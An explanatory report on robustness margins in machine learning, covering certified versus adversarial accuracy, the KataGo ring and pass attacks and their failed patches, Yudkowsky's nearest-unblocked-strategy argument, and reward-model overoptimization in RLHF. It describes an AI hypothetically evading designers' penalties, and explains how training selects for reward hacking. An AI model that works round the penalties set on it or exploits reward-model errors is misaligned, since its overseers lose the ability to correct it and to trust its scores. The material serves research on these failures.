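In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) collected results for 186 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public ranking that tests every network against the same four attacks. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) lists certified results for several methods. Both papers cover CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, where each image has 3,072 pixel values. Accuracy on unaltered images is in brackets.

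| Permitted change, CIFAR-10 | Highest accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every value by up to 8/255 | 75.3% (93.6%) | 35.3% (52.0%) |
| Length 0.5 (attack) or 0.42 (certified) | 87.3% (95.5%) | 42.5% (81.6%) |

The certified figures are for individual networks, so they are not upper limits on what can be certified. But the first row helps explain the gap. Attacks reduced the certified network's accuracy to 35.7%, and the proof already guarantees 35.3%, so a tighter proof could add at most 0.4 percentage points. The network is much less accurate even before it is attacked, because making a network easy to certify restricts what it can learn.

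On ImageNet, the most robust network in Bunzel's collection correctly classified 78.8% of unaltered images, and 62.1% when attacks could alter every value by up to 4/255. Such a change can be as long as 4/255 × 388, or about 6.1. Certificates cover much shorter changes. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. *LipNeXt* (2026) later scaled networks with a fixed Lipschitz constant to more than a billion parameters and beat earlier work of this kind by 8% at a radius of 1. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer, the design behind language models and many recent image classifiers, that has certificates at comparable radii. A transformer's attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant.

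Both kinds of protection reduce accuracy on ordinary images. The best unprotected classifiers reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet, which is 5.9 and 12.2 percentage points higher than the networks most robust to changes to every value. Bunzel notes that the newest network in RobustBench dates from 2024, so the attack results may understate what recent training methods can do.

### When length does not match meaning

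Changes of the same length count equally against a fixed radius, but people don't see them as equal. Suppose the rows of a black-and-white drawing switch between black and white 1,000 times in all. Moving the drawing one pixel sideways changes about 1,000 pixels completely, in all three colours. The length of this change is √3,000, or about 55, yet the picture still shows the same thing. Small rotations have a similar effect, and a certificate with a radius of 1 doesn't cover either kind of change.

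Researchers can certify classifiers against such changes separately. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) cites versions of smoothing that cover rotation, shifting and other changes that preserve meaning. Each certificate covers only the kinds of change its designer chose, just as a shell designed for one list of flaws may fail from another.

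Widening the radius to cover every harmless change also fails, because some short changes alter the image's meaning. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, replaced the hermit crab in an ImageNet photograph with a strawberry. The change had a length of 22, and random noise of the same length was imperceptible. A classifier with a certified radius of 55 around the original photograph would have to label the altered image "hermit crab" as well.

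Let ε* be the length of the shortest change that alters an image's true class. If some harmless change is longer than ε*, a radius below ε* excludes it, and a radius above ε* forces a wrong answer on the image whose class changed. A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as perfect classification. With such a measure, images of the same class would always be closer together than images of different classes, so a program could classify any image by copying the label of its nearest neighbour.

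Tramèr and colleagues tested the problem on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, using a network that an earlier team had trained. The network had a certified accuracy of 87% against changes of up to 0.4 in every pixel value. They altered 100 digits automatically within that limit, trying to turn each into a different digit, and asked people what they saw. The network gave the original label for 96% of the altered images but agreed with the people on only 63%. On 50 images that one of the researchers had altered by hand, it agreed with them on 12%. The certificate was mathematically correct, but its definition of a harmless change included some changes that made people see a different digit.

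An ordinary network did better on such images than the robust ones. When automatic alterations of up to 0.3 had changed people's answers, the ordinary network's labels matched the new answers 33% of the time, and those of a network trained to resist changes of that size never did. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem but didn't remove it. MNIST is an extreme case because its digits are so simple that networks can learn to resist very large changes. The ImageNet radii that Tramèr and colleagues saw in 2020 were too small for the effect to show.

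A classifier's margin around an image can be too large as well as too small, because a large margin may include images that belong to another class. Beams don't have this problem, since extra strength does not make them more likely to break.

### Do chosen errors and noise errors have the same source?

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that errors from random noise and errors from chosen changes come from the same region of wrongly classified images. Random noise occasionally lands in this region, while an adversary goes to its nearest point. On this account, the factor of 388 need not come from a separate defect that random noise never reaches.

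For a flat boundary, the error rate under noise determines the distance to the nearest error. If noise with standard deviation σ causes errors at a rate μ, the distance is −σΦ⁻¹(μ). For a CIFAR-10 image with a 1% error rate under noise with σ = 0.1, the nearest error is only 0.23 away, while the noise has a typical length of 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.54. Ford and colleagues compared this prediction with the distances to the nearest errors that an attack could find for several networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Most of the distances were close to the prediction.

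A theorem about the bell curve supports part of the argument for error regions of any shape. If 1% of the noisy copies of an image fall inside the error region, at least half of all the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error. A flat boundary gives the greatest possible distance. The theorem applies only to the noisy copies, and the original image could be further from an error than they are.

If the two kinds of error are linked, a remedy for one should help with the other. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training also reduced errors under random noise, and that training on noisy images made networks somewhat more robust to chosen changes. They also examined several published defences that had later failed under better attacks. None of them had improved accuracy under random noise, so a simple noise test would have given an early sign that they were weak.

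Passing a noise test is much weaker evidence of safety. If a classifier makes no errors on 3,000 noisy copies of an image, its error rate is probably below 0.1%. With σ = 0.1 and a flat boundary, that means the nearest error is at least 0.31 away, although the noise on a 224 × 224 image has a length of about 39. Showing the same way that the nearest error is at least 0.5 away would take about ten million copies without an error. If the boundary is not flat, an error could be much closer. Smoothing avoids this assumption because its guarantee applies to the majority vote over noisy copies, not to the original classifier.

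Noise tests can also miss an improvement in robustness. Ford and colleagues found one adversarially trained MNIST network that resisted small chosen changes better than an ordinary network but was no better under random noise. Robustness to noise also does not always carry over to other disturbances. On CIFAR-10 images with severely altered contrast, an adversarially trained network was 55% accurate, compared with 85% for an ordinary one.

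Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, studied classifier errors on an artificial task where they knew the true boundary between the classes. Mistakes on ordinary test images lay close to that boundary, where people also find the images difficult. Errors found by deliberately searching for them turned up almost everywhere, and many were obvious mistakes. Restricting the search to images that could occur in the task reduced the number of these errors by 90%, and training with random noise had a similar effect. Most of the remaining errors were close to the true boundary, and a wider margin cannot remove those because the correct answer changes nearby.

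## Go programs patched against a known attack

Designers who find that a search has got past a safeguard usually patch the safeguard and run the system again. AI safety writers argued early on that the search would then tend to find a very similar way past it. Experiments on the board game Go have since tested this prediction on programs that play far better than any human.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

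Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, set out the argument in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital. Suppose a system picks the highest-scoring option, X, and X is harmful. The designers add a penalty that they think covers X and everything like it. The system may then pick X′, the option most similar to X that does not trigger the penalty.

Yudkowsky's example is an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin, so the programmers add a 100-point penalty for that. The AI then plans to use cocaine. When they penalize every listed drug, it plans to invent a new one. After further penalties, it plans to build a machine that administers heroin, then to pay people to administer it, then to advertise it. Eventually it can't carry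 out any such plan, and it goes back to taking out the garbage. The programmers believe they have solved the problem, until the AI becomes capable enough to alter brains directly and prevent any further edits.

Let U₁ be the original score and X₁ the best available option under it. The programmers subtract a penalty P₁ to get a new score, U₂ = U₁ − P₁, and the best option under U₂ looks acceptable. When more options become available, the best option under U₂ becomes X₂, which resembles X₁ but falls just outside what P₁ penalizes.

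X′ can score so well because options just outside the ban are still close to X. Suppose the options form a continuous space in which the score changes by at most K per unit of distance, and the ban covers everything within a distance r of X. An option just outside the ban then scores at least U(X) − Kr. If X scores 100, K is 2 and r is 5, that option scores at least 90. If the behavior the designers want scores 40, it cannot be the highest-scoring option left until the ban reaches a distance of 30. In a ten-dimensional space, increasing the radius from 5 to 30 multiplies the banned volume by about 60 million.

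Yudkowsky expects the problem to recur under three conditions:

- The system chooses options by their consequences, or runs some other search in which a similar option can meet the same standard.
- The domain is too rich for anyone to describe every relevant option near X.
- The designers have no complete statement of what they value in that domain. If they had one, they could use it as the score and would not need patches.

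Tic-tac-toe fails the second condition. A designer who bans the centre square can check the other eight and confirm that none of them serves the same purpose. Chess is too large to check in this way, but its rules state exactly which final positions are wins, so a good chess program does not need an endless series of patches, though a bad one might. For example, if an early program kept moving its queen to the right edge of the board for no good reason, forbidding that move might lead it to move the queen to the left edge instead.

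When a law closes a profitable loophole, people similarly move to the closest practice that is still legal. Douglas Lenat's computer program Eurisko did the same in the early 1980s, when it designed fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required each player to hold some ships back as fuel tenders, so Eurisko used warships as tenders and swapped them with damaged ships at the front. The organisers slowed the swap for the 1982 tournament, but the new rules opened more loopholes than they closed. One new loophole favoured a ship that sank itself when damaged so that it would not slow the fleet.

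In the comments on Yudkowsky's entry, Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, accepted the reasoning but doubted that it would matter. He thought people were unlikely to build a system that maximizes a score with ad hoc penalties, because the design looked doomed from the start. Yudkowsky replied that their real disagreement might be over whether advanced systems will maximize anything over a rich set of options.

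### An attack on a superhuman program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a connected group of stones by filling all of its liberties, the empty points next to it.

KataGo is the strongest Go program available to the public, and it learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines for each move.

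In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary started as a random network and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights. An untrained adversary would lose every game to KataGo, so the researchers started it against early, weak versions and moved it on to stronger ones as it improved.

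The first adversary took 20.4 GPU-days to train, 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and this adversary got KataGo to pass when the adversary was ahead on points.

Wang and colleagues patched the flaw by hand so that KataGo could pass only when all its remaining legal moves were inside territory it held securely. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games of a new test. The patched KataGo was only slightly weaker than the unpatched version, winning 461 of 1,000 games against it with 2,048 visits per move.

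The researchers then trained an adversary against the patched program, and it found a different weakness. This adversary leads KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures it. Training took 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. With KataGo set to 4,096 visits, which makes it much stronger than the best human players, the adversary won 95.7% of games against the patched version and 97.3% against the original. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99%. The estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture.

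The adversary plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it. People can learn its attack. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

### Three defences against the ring attack

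In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that 0.08% of practice games started from positions where the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, KataGo won 94% of 2,000 games against the original adversary without search, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days. The retrained adversary used a slightly different ring and won 47% of games against the same version of KataGo searching with 4,096 visits per move.

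In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and also tested two others. The first alternated between training KataGo and training its adversary for nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo with 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The second was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, to test whether the weakness came from convolutional networks like KataGo's, which build up their representation of the board from small neighbourhoods.

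New adversaries beat all three.

| Defended program | New attack | Games won by the attack | Visits per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 91% | 512 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger, oblong ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring with a small group inside | 42% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Long ring with many stones open to capture | 81% | 512 |
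| Vision transformer | Ring with small groups inside | 78% | 65,536 |

Five of the six attacks in the table use a ring. The rings differ in size, position and especially the stones inside them. These differences are subtle to a human and make the attack no harder for a human to stop, but a program trained against one kind of ring could still lose to another. This closely fits Yudkowsky's prediction, since the search could look anywhere in the game for a new weakness and usually found one very similar to the old one.

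The exception is the gift attack, in which KataGo gives up two stones in a position where it would normally capture one back. The rules of Go forbid repeating an earlier board position, and the adversary arranges the stones so that this rule blocks the recapture. Tseng and colleagues started this adversary from an early version of the ring adversary to encourage exploration. The starting point of a search can therefore affect whether it finds a close variant of the old attack or a new one.

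A patch that leaves some attacks open can still be useful if those attacks are harder to find or carry out. The Go results are mixed. After the nine rounds, a new adversary needed only 500 GPU-days to win over 60% of games at 256 visits, less than the original adversary had needed to learn to exploit the unpatched program. But the new adversary's progress stalled after about 1,400 GPU-days, and it won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, where the original ring attack had won 97%. The adversary from the ninth round did much better against a deep search, but took 26% as much computing as the program it was attacking.

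Search also helped KataGo more once it had trained on ring positions. Raising the unpatched version's visits from 4,096 to ten million lowered the attack's win rate only from 97% to 72%, and that many visits take more than an hour per move on good home hardware. *Beyond the Board* reports that raising the December 2023 version's visits from 4,096 to 65,536 cut the attack's win rate from 65% to 27%.

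Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any single attack took little computing. Across the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training the defences. The attacker still had the advantage because it needed only one weakness that the defender had not yet trained against.

### Why training on examples did not close the gap

A KataGo developer explained the pattern in a comment on *Beyond the Board*. Fights around a ring differ in the size of the ring, the empty space it encloses, how firmly its stones connect, how many liberties each group has, and much else. Ten such features with only two values each would give 1,024 combinations. Ordinary practice games explore most kinds of fight well, but they rarely include rings, and the network's training on other fights does not transfer well enough. Each adversary finds one or two of the remaining weaknesses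 more or less by chance and then stops searching.

An earlier comment on *Go has been un-solved* proposed that the network had learned a shortcut for counting a group's liberties that works in more than 99.9% of positions. Because the shortcut so rarely fails, training would provide little data to correct it. The commenter was more than 70% confident that the main cause was this scarcity of data combined with the use of convolutional networks. The vision transformer's losses have since provided evidence against the role of convolutional networks. At 512 visits, it lost 2.5% of its games even to the original adversary, which had never played it before.

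The gift attack seems to have a similar cause. The rule against repetition makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions, and the developer found that the network's estimates in the gift positions stay the same when the rule changes. An error that almost never occurs by chance can occur in nearly every game once an opponent looks for it.

Other training methods might expose such errors earlier. Both groups of Go researchers suggested training against a varied population of opponents instead of a single copy of the program. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested such methods in another two-player game. The resulting agents were generally harder to exploit than one trained alone, but a newly trained opponent still beat each of them more than half the time. It won about 94% of the time against agents trained in a league.

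Methods that stop self-play from cycling through the same strategies have done better in some small games. *GARIP* (2026) describes a method that keeps a program close to a running average of its own past versions. In a simple coin-collecting game, a fresh opponent scored an average of −11.3 against this program and +7.8 against one held close to a fixed reference. The advantage depends on the game, since plain self-play was the hardest to exploit in a board game where it did not cycle. With language models, *GPT-Red* (2026) found that defenders trained together with attackers were more robust to unfamiliar attackers than defenders trained against fixed ones. None of these results shows that a Go program trained in these ways would withstand a new search for weaknesses.

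### Playing strength as a safety margin

KataGo's lead over human players looks like a large safety margin, since a program that beats every professional should have plenty to spare against an amateur. That inference depends on skill forming a single scale. In the common Elo rating system, a player rated D points above an opponent should win a share of games equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win rate of 97.3% would put the adversary about 620 rating points above KataGo, and amateurs who usually beat the adversary would be rated higher still. Yet KataGo beats professionals, who beat amateurs. No set of ratings can fit these results, because a rating measures how a player does against typical opponents, not how badly it can do against the opponent it handles worst.

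The attack can work even if the original margin does not shrink. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one with a two-stone handicap in his favour and KataGo limited to 20 seconds per move (Now Finance, *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金*, 2026). The researcher who used the ring attack had won while giving KataGo nine stones. The two results involve different versions and settings, so the eleven-stone difference is not an exact measure of the weakness. But it suggests that ordinary match scores are a poor guide to how KataGo will perform against an opponent who knows its weakness.

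Go should have been a favourable place to look for robustness, because the adversary can only place stones or pass, and resisting attacks is part of playing to win. Tseng and colleagues also see no fundamental trade-off between robustness and ordinary performance in Go, unlike in image classification.

### How Go differs from an AI that evades its own rules

The patches changed how KataGo, the target, played, but the adversary was always scored on the result of the game. In Yudkowsky's story, the programmers change the score of the system that is searching. The experiments therefore show that a search can find attacks similar to one that has been blocked, but they don't show that an AI will look for a way round a penalty added to its own goal.

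The third condition also works differently in Go. Like chess, Go completely defines winning, so by Yudkowsky's argument a good program should not need an endless series of patches. KataGo needed them because its network only estimates who is winning, and no search it can run in practice makes those estimates exact. It resembles the program that throws away its queen more than the ideal chess player. The complete definition of winning did not protect KataGo, and it gave the adversary an unambiguous signal to train on.

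The adversary could also play any number of games against a copy of KataGo that never changed, and a loss didn't stop it from trying again. An AI that tried to evade its own rules after release might get only a few attempts, and people might notice the first failure, but a system does get many attempts during training. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the target while an attacker is still learning to exploit it, so that the attacker would no longer face a fixed opponent.

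### Learning the rule behind the patches

One response to the nearest unblocked strategy is for the system to learn what its patches have in common. Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, and its designers forbid it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one, so they forbid that too. After several rounds, a robot that can generalize might conclude that it should not break vases at all. Even the first patch requires some generalization, because the robot has to recognise a white vase in any room and any light.

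A large enough set of patches might teach a system rules that nobody had written down. Whether it does depends partly on which rule is simpler. "Do not break vases" is simpler than a list of forbidden colours, so a learner biased toward simple rules may well find it. But if people reward a system by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may be simpler than the goal they had in mind, and the same bias would lead the system to learn the wrong goal. Yudkowsky also doubts that examples chosen by people could cover every way a strategy can be bad. For example, the set of poisonous molecules is extremely complicated, even though people describe it with one word.

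KataGo's training on ring positions tested this idea in practice. The developers gave the network examples and left it to work out the general rule. Within two months its judgement of many ring positions had changed dramatically, and it learned enough to beat the old adversary, but it did not learn the rule, which people can easily teach to a novice. Ring positions made up well under 1% of the practice games, so more of them might have helped. Wang and colleagues thought that much more of this training might eventually make the attack impractical. In the nine-round contest, though, 18% of the games were against the adversary, and that was not enough either.

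### Permitted lists and banned lists

Yudkowsky prefers listing the permitted options to listing the banned ones. An option that nobody has thought of is then excluded rather than allowed, so a designer who forgets something loses a useful option instead of letting in a harmful one.

The first Go patch, by Wang and colleagues, specified exactly when KataGo could pass and ruled out all other passes, rather than listing positions in which it should avoid passing. The rule stopped the passing attack completely, and the next adversary won no games that way. The patches against the ring attack relied on examples of dangerous positions, but attacks using new rings still worked.

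KataGo could restrict passing to a list of permitted cases because it controls when it passes and the rules of Go make the safe cases easy to define. It could not keep a whole game inside a list of approved positions, because its opponent chooses half the moves. A list strict enough to be safe may also exclude good moves that its designers did not foresee, and people use strong programs largely to find such moves.

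Permitted categories can also be too broad. If the happiness AI may "give people information", the heroin advertising campaign is still allowed. A search will tend to find the loosest entry on the list, so Yudkowsky calls for conservative categories. The designer still has to describe these categories correctly, but needs to understand only the options on the list, rather than every option that could be harmful.

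### Where the pressure comes from

In the Go experiments, researchers built the adversary on purpose. Sceptics of the wider argument doubt there would be an adversary when a company trains an AI that has no wish to break its rules. If nothing is trying to get past the safeguard, they argue, there is no reason to design it as if something were.

*Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* quotes Yudkowsky's answer: "What matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part". Training favours whatever scores well, so it can select for breaking a rule if that raises the score, even though no one involved wants the rule broken.

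The post's main evidence comes from biology. Michael Wade repeatedly selected groups of insects for having few adults, which might have favoured insects that restrained their breeding. In some groups, the insects instead ate more eggs and larvae. The passage the post quotes from Wade's paper also describes groups that took longer to develop or became less fertile, and lower fertility is close to restrained breeding. Selection produced several ways of keeping the population small, some much nastier than others, without any insect aiming at that result.

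Selecting policies for high scores can make rule-breaking common even if no policy has a motive to break the rule. Suppose that 1% of the policies a training process might produce break a rule. Scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, but the rule-breaking policies score 2 points higher on average. Rule-breakers then make up 18% of the top 1 in 36 policies, 54% of the top 1 in 340, and 88% of the top 1 in 3,900. If breaking the rule doesn't affect the score, their share stays at 1% however strict the selection, and if it lowers the score, stricter selection makes violations rarer.

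The sceptics are therefore right about rules against things that don't help the system score well, since training puts little pressure on those rules. But a rule against a shortcut that raises the score comes under more pressure as training selects more strongly for high scores, whatever the system's goals.

*Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* argues more broadly that a more capable learner is more likely to discover and act on any safety assumption that is false. If an assumption is false, the designers would be better off with a less capable system, just as they would be better off with a less capable enemy. One commenter objected that a nuclear reactor can fail because of a false assumption without understanding anything, and that an intelligent system might know an assumption was false and do nothing about it. The author replied that the important assumptions concern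 the learning system itself, such as what training will teach it. This answers the first objection better than the second, because a system that knows about a weakness will use it only if its goals or training favour doing so.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research group FAR.AI, rates a system's ability to exploit a safeguard separately from its incentive to do so. It rates the incentive as high when the safeguard supplies the training reward, and low when the system only learns to imitate examples. It also notes that the "adversary" may be just the procedure that adjusts a network's weights.

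KataGo's history fits this distinction. After its release in 2019, many enthusiasts and professionals used it for years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, no one exploited either the passing flaw or the ring. Its training strongly favored winning, but only against copies of itself that had the same blind spots, so KataGo neither fixed the flaws nor learned to exploit them. It began losing games because of them when researchers trained an opponent that was rewarded for beating it.

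## Models trained against a learned reward

The programs that beat KataGo trained on an exact signal, because the rules of Go determine who has won. No such rules determine whether an answer is helpful or a summary is clear. Developers of language models therefore often train a second neural network to predict which answers people would prefer, and then train the language model to produce answers that this network scores highly. The second network makes mistakes, and training can lead the language model to produce answers that it scores too highly.

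### How a reward model stands in for people

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) describes the two steps of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first have people pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and use these choices to train a reward model that gives any answer a single score. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

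Developers usually assume that a person picks answer i over answer j with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(rᵢ − rⱼ)))

where rᵢ and rⱼ are the rewards of the two answers. Equal rewards mean an even chance, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 means a 95% chance. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

The finished reward model can score millions of answers that nobody has read. Its scores are most reliable for answers like the ones people compared, so developers usually penalize the language model for moving far from its original behavior. Training then maximizes

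average reward − λ × KL divergence from the original model

The KL divergence, measured in nats, is the sum over all answers of each answer's new probability times the natural logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its original one. The best policy under this penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/λ) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A smaller λ means a weaker penalty and stronger optimization.

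### A reward that fails only under pressure

Gans gives an example with three possible answers to one prompt. The original model gives a good answer 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% of the time and a bad one 2% of the time. Their chances of being acceptable are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60% acceptability and 40% some irrelevant feature that people happened to favor in the comparisons, such as a confident tone. The three answers score 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0 on that feature, so their rewards are

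- good: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62
- mediocre: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.48
- bad: 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.64

The reward model ranks the two common answers correctly but gives its top score to the rare bad one. A test on ordinary answers would probably miss this, because the reward model would rank 92% of pairs correctly if testers drew random pairs of answers from the original model and ignored pairs with identical answers.

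Weakening the penalty first helps and then does harm:

| λ | Good answer | Mediocre answer | Bad answer | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.824 |
| 0.03 | 92% | 1% | 7% | 0.861 |
| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.555 |

At first, training mainly replaces mediocre answers with good ones. Once the mediocre answers are gone, training can raise the reward only by replacing good answers with bad ones. As λ approaches zero, the model gives the bad answer every time.

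In this example, a limit on the KL divergence works as a safety margin if it is the right size. A limit of 0.6 nats would stop training close to the best point, while a limit of 1.1 nats would let the whole benefit disappear. The average reward rises throughout training, so a developer looking only at the reward cannot tell which limit is better.

### The rise and fall of the gold reward

Checking a model's true quality throughout training would take many human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores, the gold reward, as the truth. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the labels. They then optimized language models from the GPT-3 series against each proxy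 and tracked the gold reward.

They optimized the proxy reward with best-of-n selection and with reinforcement learning. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The resulting output distribution has a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n from the original model's. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself.

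With both methods, the gold reward rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward closely followed these curves:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β, which differ between the two methods, describe how quickly the gain builds up and how quickly the errors overtake it.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β), and returns to zero at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, the curve would peak at d = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers, and return to zero at d = 5, or about 200 billion answers. For reinforcement learning, the curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

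Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training comparisons led to higher gold rewards, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

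Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, and it did not improve the gold reward at any given KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection to get the same improvement, so a KL limit that suits one method may be much too tight or too loose for the other.

Developers can also skip the reward model and train the language model directly on people's choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall for these methods, with GPT-4 judging the answers. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted the results well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well.

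### How far a given amount of data can go

The 2022 curves do not specify how the limit should depend on the number of human comparisons. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed an answer. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain in true reward is at most

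σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit applies because a small K leaves little room to favor better answers. The second applies because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and nobody has any information about the rest.

K should therefore grow roughly in line with ln(pM). A smaller K wastes some of the data, and a larger one lets training exploit the reward model's errors with no prospect of a real gain. Because this growth is logarithmic, 500 times as many comparisons justify raising K by only about 6 nats.

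Aouad and colleagues tested the part of the formula that concerns data. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to supply up to 300,000 labels. They then trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on datasets ranging from 600 comparisons to the full set, and found the highest gold reward that optimization could reach with each proxy. A straight line in √(ln M) explained 94.7% to 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, even when they added noise that changed a third of the labels. A line in √M explained only about 70% to 80%. For the smallest proxy, ln M did about as well as its square root, so the exact formula remains uncertain. The experiments used no human labels, and they only selected or reweighted answers from an existing language model rather than training one.

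### How the margin has to grow with the search

A developer could instead accept an answer only if its reward exceeds the required level by a fixed margin. The margin needed depends on how many answers the search compares, because choosing the highest score also favors answers whose rewards are greatly overestimated (the optimizer's curse).

Suppose the search compares k options, and each score has an error that follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. For any positive number t, the average size of the largest error is at most

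(ln k)/t + tσ²/2

This bound is lowest at t = √(2 ln k)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln k), or 3.7σ for a thousand options and 5.3σ for a million. The exact averages, given earlier, are slightly lower.

Now suppose the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x² for x ≥ 1, a power-law tail with exponent 2. Among k options, an average of k/x² have errors larger than x. That average is 1 when x = √k, so the largest error is typically about 32 among a thousand options and 1,000 among a million.

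Other tails fall in between. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that if the chance of an error larger than x shrinks like e^(−x^θ), the largest of k errors grows like (ln k)^(1/θ).

| Chance of an error above x | Margin needed | 1,000 options | 1,000,000 options | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | σ√(2 ln k) | 3.7σ | 5.3σ | 1.4 times |
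| e^(−x) | ln k | 6.9 | 13.8 | 2 times |
| e^(−√x) | (ln k)² | 48 | 191 | 4 times |
| 1/x² | √k | 32 | 1,000 | 32 times |

The rows use different units of error, so only the last column can be compared across rows. A fixed margin of 5σ is enough for roughly 270,000 options with a bell curve, while a margin of 5 units is enough for 25 with the power law.

### Whether selection still finds good options

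An option can win with a large error in its score and still be good. Suppose half of all options are good, with a true value of 1, and half are bad, with a true value of 0. Each option's score is its true value plus an error, and a selector keeps the options that score above a pass mark. If the pass mark is 5, a good option needs an error above 4 to pass, and a bad one needs an error above 5. The next table shows how many good options pass for each bad one.

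| Chance of an error above x | Pass mark 2 | Pass mark 5 | Pass mark 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, σ = 1 | 7 | 110 | more than 10⁴³ |
| e^(−x) | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 1/x² | 4 | 1.6 | 1.02 |

If errors follow a bell curve, an error of 5 is much rarer than an error of 4, so stricter selection keeps raising the share of good options among those selected. If the errors have an exponential tail, raising the cutoff reduces the number of good and bad options by the same proportion, so the share of good ones stays the same. If the errors follow a power law, an error of 101 is almost as common as an error of 100, so a very strict selector does no better than one that picks at random, whereas moderate selection would have given four good options for every bad one.

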